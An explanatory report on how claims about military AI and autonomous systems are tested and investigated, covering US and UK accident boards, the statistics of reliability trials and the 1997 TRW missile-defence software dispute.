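# How claims about military AI and autonomous systems are verified and their failures investigated

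## Who tests defence AI and who investigates when it fails

Military artificial intelligence is software that does military work that once needed a person's eye or judgement, such as steering an aircraft, spotting a vehicle in video or ranking possible targets. It is used in two broad kinds of system. An autonomous system is a vehicle or weapon that chooses some of its own actions once someone starts it. An AI decision-support system sorts data and proposes options, often targets, to the people who decide.

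Armed forces buy much of their AI and autonomous technology from companies. Most of what outsiders hear about a new system comes from contractor claims, which are statements by the company that builds it about the system's performance, safety or part in a failure. Governments check these claims by testing the system before troops depend on it and by investigating when it fails. The United States and Britain publish their investigation rules in some detail, and most of the public evidence comes from those two countries.

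### From company trials to the squadron

An imaginary uncrewed jet flies beside a crewed fighter. Once the fighter's pilot gives it a task, it keeps its distance, avoids the ground and picks its route on its own.

The manufacturer runs the first flight trials and pays for them, from its own funds or from a development contract. Its engineers hold the flight data, the simulator logs and the record of which software version flew on which day. The government receives whatever the contract obliges the company to hand over. The company can show customers a flight that went well without showing them the ones that went badly.

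When a service decides to buy a system, a military team called the programme office manages the purchase and answers for its cost and schedule. The office organises developmental tests, which are run during design to find and fix faults, often with the contractor or by the contractor. Government testers now see the data too, and the programme's budget usually pays for their work. Because these tests are meant to find faults, finding one matters less than how the programme office handles it. The office can order a repair and repeat the test, but it can also relax the requirement or accept the fault as a known limitation, and the public seldom learns of those decisions.

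In operational tests, ordinary military users operate a production-like system in realistic conditions. Each American service has a test organisation for this, outside the programme office. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983 and the Secretary of Defense cut back in 2025, oversees the testing of programmes on its oversight list. DOT&E reports to both the Secretary and Congress, so a programme manager cannot quietly rewrite its conclusions.

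A programme manager has other ways to affect the result. The programme usually pays for the aircraft, range time and targets used in a test, and DOT&E cannot assess a trial that nobody funded. Under the middle tier of acquisition, an American purchasing route that speeds up prototyping and early fielding by skipping many of the usual steps, a unit may receive the jet before anyone has run a full operational test. Officials can also keep a finding from the public by classifying it.

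Before the jet joins a squadron, someone has to accept the remaining risk. In Britain that decision relies on a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Two American boards for one crash

If the jet were destroyed in a crash some months into service, the accident would be a Class A mishap, the Air Force's most serious category. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) defines this as a mishap that causes at least $2.5 million in damage, destroys a military aircraft, or causes a death or permanent total disability. This includes the loss of a jet with no pilot on board, because Air Force safety rules count uncrewed aircraft as aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) requires every American service to conduct both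 a safety investigation and a legal one after certain accidents.

The only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent future accidents. In *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), the Department of the Air Force leaves all other purposes to legal inquiries, and it forbids commanders to use a safety report even to decide whether to open such an inquiry. The convening authority is the senior officer who orders the safety investigation, appoints its members and approves its report. For a crashed jet, this is normally the head of the major command that owned it. Members must have no personal interest in the outcome.

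Company representatives may advise the safety board as technical experts but cannot be primary members. Their advice is hard to do without when the aircraft is autonomous, because the people best able to read the flight software are usually those who wrote it. Contractors normally pay for their own travel, and the host base and the board members' own commands cover most of the other costs, so the service under investigation pays for much of the investigation.

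The accident investigation board is the separate legal inquiry. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), the board investigates all the facts, writes a public report, and preserves evidence for lawsuits, claims and discipline. The Air Force briefs the next of kin on the report in person. The board's president gives an opinion on the accident, and the commander who convened the board then approves the report. Approval means only that the report meets the legal requirements, so the commander may still disagree with the opinion. The Army and Navy hold equivalent inquiries under other names.

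The safety board writes its report in two parts. It gives the factual part to the accident board, which includes all of it in its own report. The safety board withholds the confidential part, which contains its deliberations and any statements witnesses gave in confidence. To keep the two inquiries separate, the Department of the Air Force bars anyone who advised the safety board from advising the accident board's legal inquiry. Members of the accident board may read the confidential part only after their own report has final approval, and only if they need it for operational safety.

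### What safety privilege protects

Safety privilege is the rule that keeps those statements and opinions from being released or used in punishment or lawsuits. To see why the military wants it, suppose an engineer at the manufacturer knows that her team skipped a check before the last software update that would have shown whether the update broke anything that used to work. Without the privilege, if she admits this to the accident board, her words may end up in a public report and in a court case against her employer.

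An Air Force safety investigator can promise confidentiality to a witness who seems reluctant to speak or has an obvious interest in staying silent. The rules forbid blanket offers to all witnesses, and a false statement loses all protection. If the witness accepts and tells the truth, the Air Force cannot use the statement to discipline anyone or to decide who owes damages, and it will refuse to release it under the Freedom of Information Act. This lets the safety board learn about a problem such as a skipped check within days, while other jets with the same software are still flying.

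The Department of the Air Force's *PSI Cover Sheet* (2023) justifies the privilege partly by speed, citing a national defence need for rapid and accurate assessment of causes. American courts have also accepted the argument that the privilege encourages candour. The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* recounts that in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984) the Supreme Court called the privilege well recognised and confirmed that it protects material from freedom-of-information requests. Courts have also protected investigators' own analysis, on the ground that releasing it could make them less frank. The candour argument is plausible, but it rests on a judgement about how people behave under threat, and nobody can test that judgement by investigating the same crash with and without the promise.

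Because the safety board's findings are privileged, outsiders can read the accident board's opinion but cannot compare it with what the safety board concluded. Even Air Force mechanics must sign a non-disclosure agreement to get the full picture of a mishap, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps*. A manufacturer can know more about why its jet crashed than the victims' families do, because it may see privileged findings that it needs to correct a defect, though the rules keep them from its lawyers and publicity staff.

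### Who can change the findings

Under Department of the Air Force rules, a convening authority who receives a safety report can accept it, send the board back to investigate further, or dismiss the board and convene a new one. The rules also call for a report free of outside influence and restrict who may hear the findings early. Even so, the power to replace a board is a lot to leave with the commander whose unit lost the aircraft.

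The Air Force's Chief of Safety then issues a final evaluation, which becomes the service's official position on the causes and may differ from the board's. The board's report stays on file beside it, so readers with access to the safety system can see any reversal. A commander may formally accept the risk of not acting on a recommendation, and the Air Force Safety Center may then close the recommendation.

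The convening authority for a safety investigation depends on the jet's stage of development and ownership. If the manufacturer has built the jet but the Air Force has not yet accepted delivery, the convening authority decides whether to investigate. If the Air Force owns the jet and has lent it to the company for test or experimental work, the commander who negotiated the contract convenes the board. Air Force Materiel Command convenes the board if it has taken the jet over from another command for testing. An autonomous aircraft is most likely to behave unexpectedly while its software is new, and in that period the organisation that buys or tests it also picks the investigators.

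### Strikes, misconduct and crime

When a weapon works as its makers intended but hits the wrong people, or a decision-support system helps staff choose a bad target, the military usually holds a command inquiry instead of using either board. There may be no wreckage and no defect. A commander appoints an officer to establish what happened and report back. The commander holds the evidence, sets the questions and decides what to release.

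A US Army investigation in 2026 shows how the scope of an inquiry can affect its outcome. It examined an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March. According to the Associated Press report *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, carried by The Times of Israel, an unnamed official said that investigators looked for the facts and circumstances of the attack, and that a search for wrongdoing would have needed a different approach. The inquiry recommended no discipline, and its findings were not yet public. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the strike, complained to Congress and asked for an outside investigation, saying that the military "investigating itself just isn't really working".

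An inspector general's inquiry examines the conduct of officials or the running of a programme. The military services have inspectors general within their own chains of command. When an accident board uncovers misconduct by a colonel or a more senior official, the U.S. Air Force requires the convening authority to follow the inspector general's rules. The Pentagon's Inspector General sits outside the services, receives a separate budget from Congress and reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. Under the Inspector General Act, the Secretary may halt one of that office's inquiries on certain national security grounds, but Congress must then be notified.

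Criminal investigators look for an offence and a suspect. If a safety board finds evidence that a crime caused the crash, its members must stop at once and tell the convening authority, who decides whether and when they may resume. The criminal investigators receive the names of all witnesses and all the unprivileged evidence, but not the privileged statements. The safety board would therefore not pass on our engineer's admission, and the criminal investigators would have to question her themselves.

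### The British arrangement

Britain assigns investigations to the Defence Safety Authority, a body outside the fighting commands. Until the authority's launch in 2015, those commands were responsible for such inquiries, except in air safety, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *New Defence Safety Authority launched today*. The ministry's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) gives the authority operational independence and protection from undue financial, political or operational pressure. Its Director General, a three-star officer, answers to the Secretary of State for Defence through the Second Permanent Secretary, a senior civil servant, but can go directly to the Secretary of State if nobody deals with a safety concern.

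The Defence Safety Authority's Defence Accident Investigation Branch carries out "no-blame" investigations across land, sea and air. After a serious accident, its investigators secure the evidence and send a short report to the authority's Director General, who alone decides whether to hold a safety inquiry and what kind. The more serious kind is a service inquiry, governed by regulations made under the Armed Forces Act 2006. According to the authority's *Investigations*, its service inquiries are the only ones convened outside a military chain of command.

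For inquiries involving an aircraft, the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiries and Non-Statutory Inquiries* asks for panel members from outside the chain of command of the aircraft and the people involved, and usually for a president from a different service. According to an older consultation paper on the authority's inquiries, only Crown servants or military personnel could sit on a panel. The authority pays the reasonable costs. Senior stakeholders may comment only on the facts in the provisional report.

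If the imaginary jet had crashed in British service, the public could probably read more about it. The authority usually publishes a redacted version of the whole service inquiry report, including findings and recommendations, whereas the American safety board's analysis stays secret. A service inquiry can get testimony by other means, because it takes evidence on oath and can seek orders that compel civilian witnesses. Under British rules, the safety inquiry should also continue alongside any police investigation wherever possible, whereas American safety investigators must stop if they find evidence of a crime.

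The Director General can still limit what the public learns about an accident by choosing a non-statutory inquiry over a service inquiry. A non-statutory inquiry may consist of one person, cannot compel civilian witnesses and does not routinely lead to a public report. The Defence Safety Authority lists the risk to reputation from media attention among the factors in deciding whether to convene a service inquiry, which presumably makes one more likely when an accident is already in the news. The structure is also awkward because the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, belongs to the same organisation as the accident investigators. An inquiry that blamed a weak rule would therefore go to the officer responsible for the regulator.

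Australia has a similar body, the Defence Flight Safety Bureau, which answers to the Chief of Air Force. Many other states that buy or build autonomous weapons don't publish their investigation rules or findings in as much detail, so outsiders know far less about how those systems fail.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Officials use the word "independence" for three kinds of separation, and a checker can have one without the others. Independence from the contractor means that nobody with a commercial stake controls the finding. Independence from the programme office means that the checkers do not answer to the people whose budget and schedule a bad result could hurt. Independence from the chain of command means that the officers who ordered or supervised the operation do not appoint the investigators or approve the report.

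| Checker | From the contractor | From the programme office | From the chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testers | Partly: company staff often take part | No | No |
| A service's operational testers | Largely | Yes, though the programme pays for much of the test | No: they answer to their service's leaders |
| DOT&E | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on money | Outside the services, under the Secretary of Defense |
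| US safety or accident board | Largely: company experts advise | Depends on who convenes it | No: a commander convenes it |
| Command inquiry | Usually | Usually | No |
| Pentagon Inspector General | Yes | Yes | Outside the services, under the Secretary of Defense |
| British service inquiry under the Defence Safety Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, but inside the ministry |

The American boards are weakest on independence, the table's last column. They have strict rules against interference, but the officer who enforces those rules also has a unit and a reputation to protect. The British entry looks better because the UK Ministry of Defence treats independence as organisational separation between those who carry out defence activities and those who regulate them. That separation exists only within the ministry. Every body in the table ultimately answers to a defence minister or secretary. DOT&E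 and the Pentagon Inspector General must also report to Congress, so a Secretary who dislikes their findings is not their only reader.

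## How much a set of trials can prove

An independent checker still has to decide how many trials are enough, and that number is often more than the budget allows. Suppose the imaginary jet flies 20 test runs beside a crewed fighter and completes all of them safely. It may be very reliable, or it may fail one run in ten, since a jet that bad would still complete all 20 runs safely about 12% of the time.

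### The sums behind a clean record

If the jet has the same chance p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't help predict the next, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p therefore gives the highest failure rate that still fits the record, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Above about 30 runs, this is very close to 3/n.

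| Clean runs | Highest failure rate that still fits (95% upper bound) | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Twenty clean runs still allow a failure rate of about 14%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, which is more than four years of flying at two runs a day. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs, and a second raises it to about 6,300. More modest claims need far fewer runs. For example, 14 hits in a row are enough to support a hit rate of at least 80%.

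A weapon that hits on 19 of 20 shots has a measured hit rate of 95%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from 75.1% to 99.9%. A weapon with a true rate at the lower end would score 19 or more hits only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would score 19 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A contractor's claim of "95% accuracy" from 20 shots is thus compatible with a weapon that misses about one shot in four.

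Published bounds for the same data can differ slightly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, gives 83.2% as the lowest success rate compatible with 20 successes in 20 trials, whereas the table implies 86%. The survey's figure is lower because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. The survey also warns that a gap between 60% and 70% over 20 trials, or 12 successes against 14, may be noise, so a gap of that size is a weak reason to choose one drone over another.

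### Choosing which trials to show

These calculations assume that the reader sees every trial. A system that works 60% of the time will succeed in all five trials of a demonstration with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%. If the company holds ten such demonstrations, the chance that at least one is perfect is 1 − (1 − 0.078)^10, or about 55%. If it releases only the film of a perfect one, viewers see five real successes and cannot tell the system from one that almost never fails.

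If a system that succeeds 60% of the time flies 20 independent runs, the chance of five successes in a row somewhere in the series is about 48%. An unedited clip of five straight hits therefore proves little unless the total number of runs is also reported.

Testers can also shift a result by deciding afterwards which trials count. If a weapon hits 15 times in 20 and the testers then exclude three of the five misses, blaming the target drone or the range equipment, the score rises from 75% to 88%. Some of those exclusions may be fair, since a trial in which the target drone crashes on its own provides little evidence about the weapon. Testers can guard against biased exclusions by writing the rules before the first shot and applying them to hits as well as misses.

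### When the test differs from the war

A system's failure rate depends on the mix of conditions it is tested in. If the jet succeeds on 95% of runs in clear weather and 40% in fog, a test programme with one foggy day in ten will measure about 90% success, but the jet would succeed on about 68% of runs in a campaign where half the days are foggy. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that test cases for AI must include the important conditions in proportion to how often they occur in use. Techniques that reduce the number of tests by efficiently covering combinations of conditions don't preserve these proportions. For a weapon, though, nobody knows the right proportions until the war starts.

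Performance can also fall unevenly as conditions worsen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) measured how well image-recognition software found drones in increasingly thick fog. The software's accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.545 in total, with 0.194 of that drop coming in the first step from clear air to light fog. A tester who measured only clear air and dense fog and assumed a steady decline between them would greatly overestimate accuracy in light fog. The software mostly failed by missing drones, so an operator would have seen an empty screen.

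An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions in which a system fails and then creating them. A fault that appeared once in 500 test runs can become routine once an enemy finds the jamming signal that triggers it. The X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it, is the best-known test aircraft for AI air combat, but it gives little evidence of how a system would perform against such an enemy. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it can fly live engagements but does not cover real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The paper presents a rival simulator, so its writers have a reason to stress these gaps.

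Failures also tend to cluster. If the jet flies its 20 runs over four days, and each day's wind and satellite reception largely determine the results, the test is closer to four trials than 20. Four trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. Ten drones that run identical software and face the same jammer may amount to one trial. Running time can also link failures. In 1991, a clock error in Patriot missile batteries grew with every hour the system stayed on.

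Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found scenarios with linked trials in which a system with no failures deserves less confidence than one with a few. Strongly linked trials would produce long runs without failure, so such a run may reflect one stretch of easy conditions. Salako and Zhao also found that assuming independence sometimes gives a cautious estimate of reliability instead of an inflated one.

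### What a software update does to old evidence

A record of runs without failure applies to the software version that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version, and says that each new version of a self-driving car needs some road testing of its own. A repair can introduce a more serious fault than the one it removed. This is harder to rule out in learned software, because retraining can change behaviour on inputs that the engineers did not mean to affect.

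Frequent updates can therefore keep a system permanently unproven. If the jet's manufacturer issues new software every two weeks and the test team flies 40 runs in between, no version can have more than 40 clean runs. Judged on those runs alone, each version could have a failure rate of up to 7%.

Discarding all the earlier evidence seems too strict, particularly after a small change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers the related case of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new environment, and proposes giving the old evidence less weight. To see how much the result depends on the weight, suppose the old software flew 3,000 runs without a failure and the new version has flown 20.

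| Share of the old runs that counts | Effective clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,020 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 320 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 50 | 6% |
| None | 20 | 14% |

The flight data do not show which row is right. Someone has to judge how much the update changed, and the people who know the code best usually work for the manufacturer.

### Why nobody can test their way to one in a billion

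Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing for software that must almost never fail. The first, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for aircraft control. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, which is 1.14 million years for a single copy or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side. One failure would also be too few for a firm estimate.

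Speeding up the tests helps only when software acts rarely. If a program takes one input a day and a tester can check each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate of the testing time drops to about 1.3 years. Flight control software takes in around ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. A system that proposes a few targets a day also acts rarely, but someone has to establish whether each answer was right, and that can take far longer than producing it.

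They also examined whether engineers could reach the goal by fixing faults as they appeared and projecting the improvement forward. For one program from an earlier experiment, they projected that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Engineers find the most frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, saw the same pattern in test data from a command-and-control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and at the 130th it was 70 times the expected wait.

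Redundancy doesn't solve this problem. Separate teams can write several versions of a program, and the system can use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the combined failure rate is tiny. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 such versions, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because different programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases.

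Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be confident that a system will run a billion hours without failure, one would need to see it run for about a billion hours without failure.

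Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because protection against an enemy depends on sophisticated technology. A drone that misses one target in ten may be worth buying, and a few dozen realistic shots can test that claim. The limits of trials matter much more for errors that a military would almost never tolerate, such as firing on a friendly aircraft. If a system identifies 100,000 objects a year and makes that mistake once in 10,000 identifications, it makes ten such mistakes a year. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take about 30,000 correct identifications in a row under realistic conditions.

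### Evidence that can reduce the flying

Engineers have several replies to the 1993 arguments, and the most direct is that testers rarely start in complete ignorance. They may have mathematical proofs about parts of the code or records from similar systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines such evidence with road tests of autonomous vehicles using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method assumes the least favourable case that fits them. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a meaningful number on software reliability in at least one case, but probably not in every case.

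The weakness is that the conclusion may depend mostly on the prior evidence. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who wants to show a typical life of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially believe that figure before testing starts. Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, even good results eventually lower it.

Poor record-keeping can also distort the result. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarse log would show only four failures. They found that assessors who lack the detail can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously. For an air-defence system, the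 missing detail might be whether it ignored an incoming missile or reported an airliner as a missile.

Testers can run as many simulated trials as their computing power allows. A million runs without a failure would put the failure rate inside the simulator below about 3 in a million. To apply that figure to the aircraft, testers need to know how often the aircraft behaves differently from the simulator, and they can learn that only by flying it. If 20 flights all match the simulator, the aircraft could still behave differently on up to 14% of flights. More simulated runs would not lower that 14%, so the 20 flights limit what the million runs can show about the aircraft.

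*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller trained in simulation to steer an aircraft into a target. Early flights went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the controller or the vision system was at fault. To test the controller without vision, they replaced the target with a set of coordinates and flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight against a moving one. They judged that the controller had transferred successfully to real flight. However, flight conditions differed from the simulation. The simulation had always ended at the target, whereas the real aircraft flew through it and sometimes turned hard to find it again. In earlier flights, the controller had also received only 10 to 20 updates a second, after training on 40 to 50. Even 14 perfect engagements would be consistent with a failure rate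 as high as 19%, at 95% confidence, and none of these tested whether the aircraft could see a real target.

Simulation is more trustworthy when testers use it to look for faults. If a simulated failure also happens in flight, the fault is real, even if the simulator gets other things wrong. Testers can search a million simulated runs for the worst cases and use their few real flights to test those, as long as nobody reports the results as average performance.

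Engineers can also add a runtime limit, a simpler program that overrides any command that would take the system outside set bounds. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of flights with such limits on the X-62 VISTA, with a human pilot in the loop. The limits held at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The researchers chose those points, so the result doesn't give a failure rate, but trying to break the limits is a harder test than ordinary flying.

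The benefit of a limiter depends on it and the main software failing for different reasons. If each fails once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million runs. If both read the same faulty altimeter, they could fail together nearly once in 1,000 runs. Limits also work best on quantities that engineers can define and measure, such as height or speed. No comparably simple check can determine whether a truck is carrying soldiers or families.

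Staged fielding puts a system into service in small steps. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a jet that has flown 1,000 hours without a failure has a 91% chance of flying the next 100 without one, so a squadron might allow 100 more hours, review the results and then allow more. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version for self-driving cars, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The method limits early harm, but the people near the first aircraft are still at risk. Peacetime hours are also weak evidence of how the system will perform once an enemy starts jamming.

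### Testing AI that advises commanders

These methods are harder to apply to decision-support systems, because testers often struggle to define a failure. Two benchmarks avoid this difficulty by setting questions in advance. *SALUTE* (2026) has eight tasks drawn from military doctrine and news, with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Its developers' defence-adapted language model beat two general-purpose versions of the same model on all eight, though another language model graded at least some of the open answers. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading language models on military decision-making and found that closed models consistently outperformed open ones. Such scores can help a buyer choose between models, but they measure performance on the benchmark's questions, which are not a sample of what a headquarters would ask in a war.

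In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, an agentic system meant to scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options, and promised to test it rigorously. Agentic systems pursue a goal through many steps, choosing their own sources and tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing methods could test such systems rigorously. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that repeated trials are independent and that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. They concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight. They ran no tests of their own and could not see classified programmes, so the finding concerns published methods and is largely an inference from how the systems work.

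In one scenario, a system keeps a record of shipping from one watch to the next. It stores its guesses alongside real sightings, and those guesses affect what it does next. Its behaviour can drift for weeks while the version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. Freezing its memory would keep the test evidence valid but remove the ability the navy bought it for.

Richard and colleagues still think testers can support narrower claims, such as that a system is fit for one defined role, or that its answers vary by a measured amount from run to run. They also propose that test evidence should have an expiry date and that a named person should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. A commander would then know when the evidence for a system had expired, even if nobody had changed its software.

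## Company tests and demonstrations as evidence

Statistics from a set of trials are reliable only if someone counts every trial and defines failure beforehand. In a company's own tests, the company does both. It also chooses the range, weather and target, keeps the recordings, and writes the report in which it declares the test a success. Even an accurate report may be of little use to a buyer, because the buyer can't see which choices shaped it.

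The best-documented example is an American missile-defence test from 1997. The software being tested had to pick one dangerous object out of a group, much as target-recognition software does now, and four sets of reviewers spent years trying to establish whether it had succeeded.

### TRW's claim

In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing a kill vehicle, the part of a defensive missile that destroys an incoming warhead by hitting it above the atmosphere. An attacker can release decoys alongside the warhead, so the kill vehicle has to distinguish between them. Boeing was building one candidate, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software for this task. The fullest public account is *Missile Defense* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

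Before the flight, engineers ran simulations to predict the infrared signal of each kind of object, and called the predictions reference data. A sensor then measured the real signals, and TRW's software ranked the objects by how closely their signals matched the one predicted for the warhead.

In June 1997 a rocket carried Boeing's sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and a set of decoys, with no attempt to intercept them. Programme officials saw the flight as an experiment to reduce risk in later tests, and decided only just before launch to use it to assess the software as well. TRW ran the software on the ground afterwards. In August the two companies reported that the software had picked out the mock warhead, that the test was a "success" and that the sensor's performance was "excellent".

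The sensor had not cooled to the intended temperature, its power supply had added noise to the signals, and it had reported false targets at more than 200 times the rate Boeing allowed. Boeing had known about the cooling and power problems before launch and had waived most of its requirements. When GAO asked how Boeing could call this performance excellent, the company answered that it knew of no other sensor that would have produced useful data in those conditions. Sensor experts hired by GAO did find that the warm detectors had reduced the detection distance by only about 7%. Boeing's answer may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that the sensor performed excellently.

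Boeing also reported that the sensor had found the targets at 107% of the required distance, while a revised version of the report put detection at about two-thirds of the "nominal" distance. Boeing explained that the nominal distance was the longer range a sensor would reach if it worked as designed. Neither company could give GAO a document showing that figure. Under the original requirement, the sensor also had to meet the distance, detection rate and false alarm limit at the same time, and it had far exceeded the false alarm limit.

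TRW's central claim rested on about a third of the signals the sensor collected. The companies did not put this in writing until April 1998. Most of the omitted signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the software would have kept losing track of the objects and starting again. The automatic tracking didn't work yet, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand. An operational kill vehicle could not omit signals from difficult periods or rely on an engineer to track objects.

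TRW had also left out the last few seconds of sensor data. One explanation was that the objects were leaving the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had cut the data several seconds before that happened. Boeing said that the images had begun to blur and that this would not happen in a real interception. When the companies later analysed a few more seconds, one decoy began to rise in the ranking, though the mock warhead still ranked first. GAO could not tell which object the software would have chosen in the remaining seconds.

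In December 1997 the companies told officials that TRW had responded to the climbing object by changing the model that produced the reference data, and that the software then gave the warhead more weight. Adjusting predictions after a flight is a normal way to develop software, but the flight that prompted the change can't serve as evidence that the changed software works.

### What each reviewer could see

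The dispute had started before the flight. Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer whom TRW hired in 1995, helped to evaluate a filter that the company planned to add to the software to extract one more characteristic from each signal. In February 1996 she told TRW that the filter didn't work and demanded that the company inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep part of any money recovered. TRW dropped the filter in October, saying that the kill vehicle's processor was too limited to run it. Schwartz later added the charge that TRW's reports on the 1997 flight had misrepresented its software.

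The Justice Department, which decides whether to take over such suits, asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to look into hers. During that investigation, Nichols Research Corporation, a firm that already helped the programme office oversee Boeing, examined the software and reported on it in December 1997. Its engineers read the code line by line and ran it on 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45. But they had told the software exactly what the warhead and decoys would look like, and all 48 attacks were simpler than the cluster of objects in the real flight. Nichols also had the raw flight signals. Its engineers thought that running the software on them would take about two weeks once they had everything they needed, but Nichols never did it, citing limited resources.

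The lead investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the programme office turned to an advisory group called the Phase One Engineering Team, which assigned five scientists from three government-funded research centres. They wrote their own version of the software's main steps and ran it on the same third of the flight data that TRW had used, which Boeing and then TRW had already processed. In January 1999 they reported essentially the same result as TRW. They judged the software well designed but fragile, because it was unlikely to work unless the predictions closely matched what the sensor detected.

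One of the five team members told GAO that using the companies' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw signals. But she had alleged that TRW left out the final seconds of data because the software was choosing a decoy. The team could not test that allegation using only the data TRW had selected.

| Reviewer | What it worked from | What it did not do |
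|---|---|---|
| Nichols Research | TRW's code and 48 simulated attacks | Run the code on the flight signals, which it had |
| Phase One Engineering Team | A third of the flight signals, processed by the companies, and 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations | Process the raw signals or examine the other two-thirds |
| Justice Department | The two studies above and advice from two Army legal offices | Commission a test on the full data |
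| GAO | Company reports, interviews and outside experts on the sensor | Run the software |

GAO concluded that neither technical study had "definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim". GAO lacked the engineers and computers to rerun the analysis, so it would not vouch for the claim. TRW said its engineers had later run a newer version of the software on a larger set of signals and that the software had again chosen the warhead, but GAO found no such analysis in the August 1997 report. GAO's account, published six years after Schwartz sued, mentions no one outside the two companies who had run the software on the whole flight.

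The Phase One team was independent of Boeing and TRW, but the office whose programme was in question had asked for the review. Officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the members were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical, and that a panel on a contested question should include critics. The programme official said he could have set up such a panel but had wanted people who already knew the subject and could finish in one or two months. The review took about eight months. The programme then chose Raytheon's rival kill vehicle for the next flight test, so the team's prediction that the software would succeed in that test went untested.

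### Why the lawsuit settled nothing

In March 1999 the Justice Department declined to join the suit. The Army command that managed the contract had told the department that the companies' bills were not false claims, partly because a research contract that reimburses costs requires only a contractor's "best efforts", so a company can fail completely and still bill honestly. The command's letter gave this legal opinion and cited the Nichols and Phase One studies, but it included no new test of the software.

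GAO's investigators concluded that the contractors had disclosed the test's key results and limitations in writing by April 1998. Project officials said the companies had already told them everything in person in late August 1997, though nobody could produce a record of it. The project office did not pass the problems on to others in the Pentagon, reasoning that it was the office responsible for the contract. The disclosure that cleared the companies therefore went only to people with their own interest in the programme's success.

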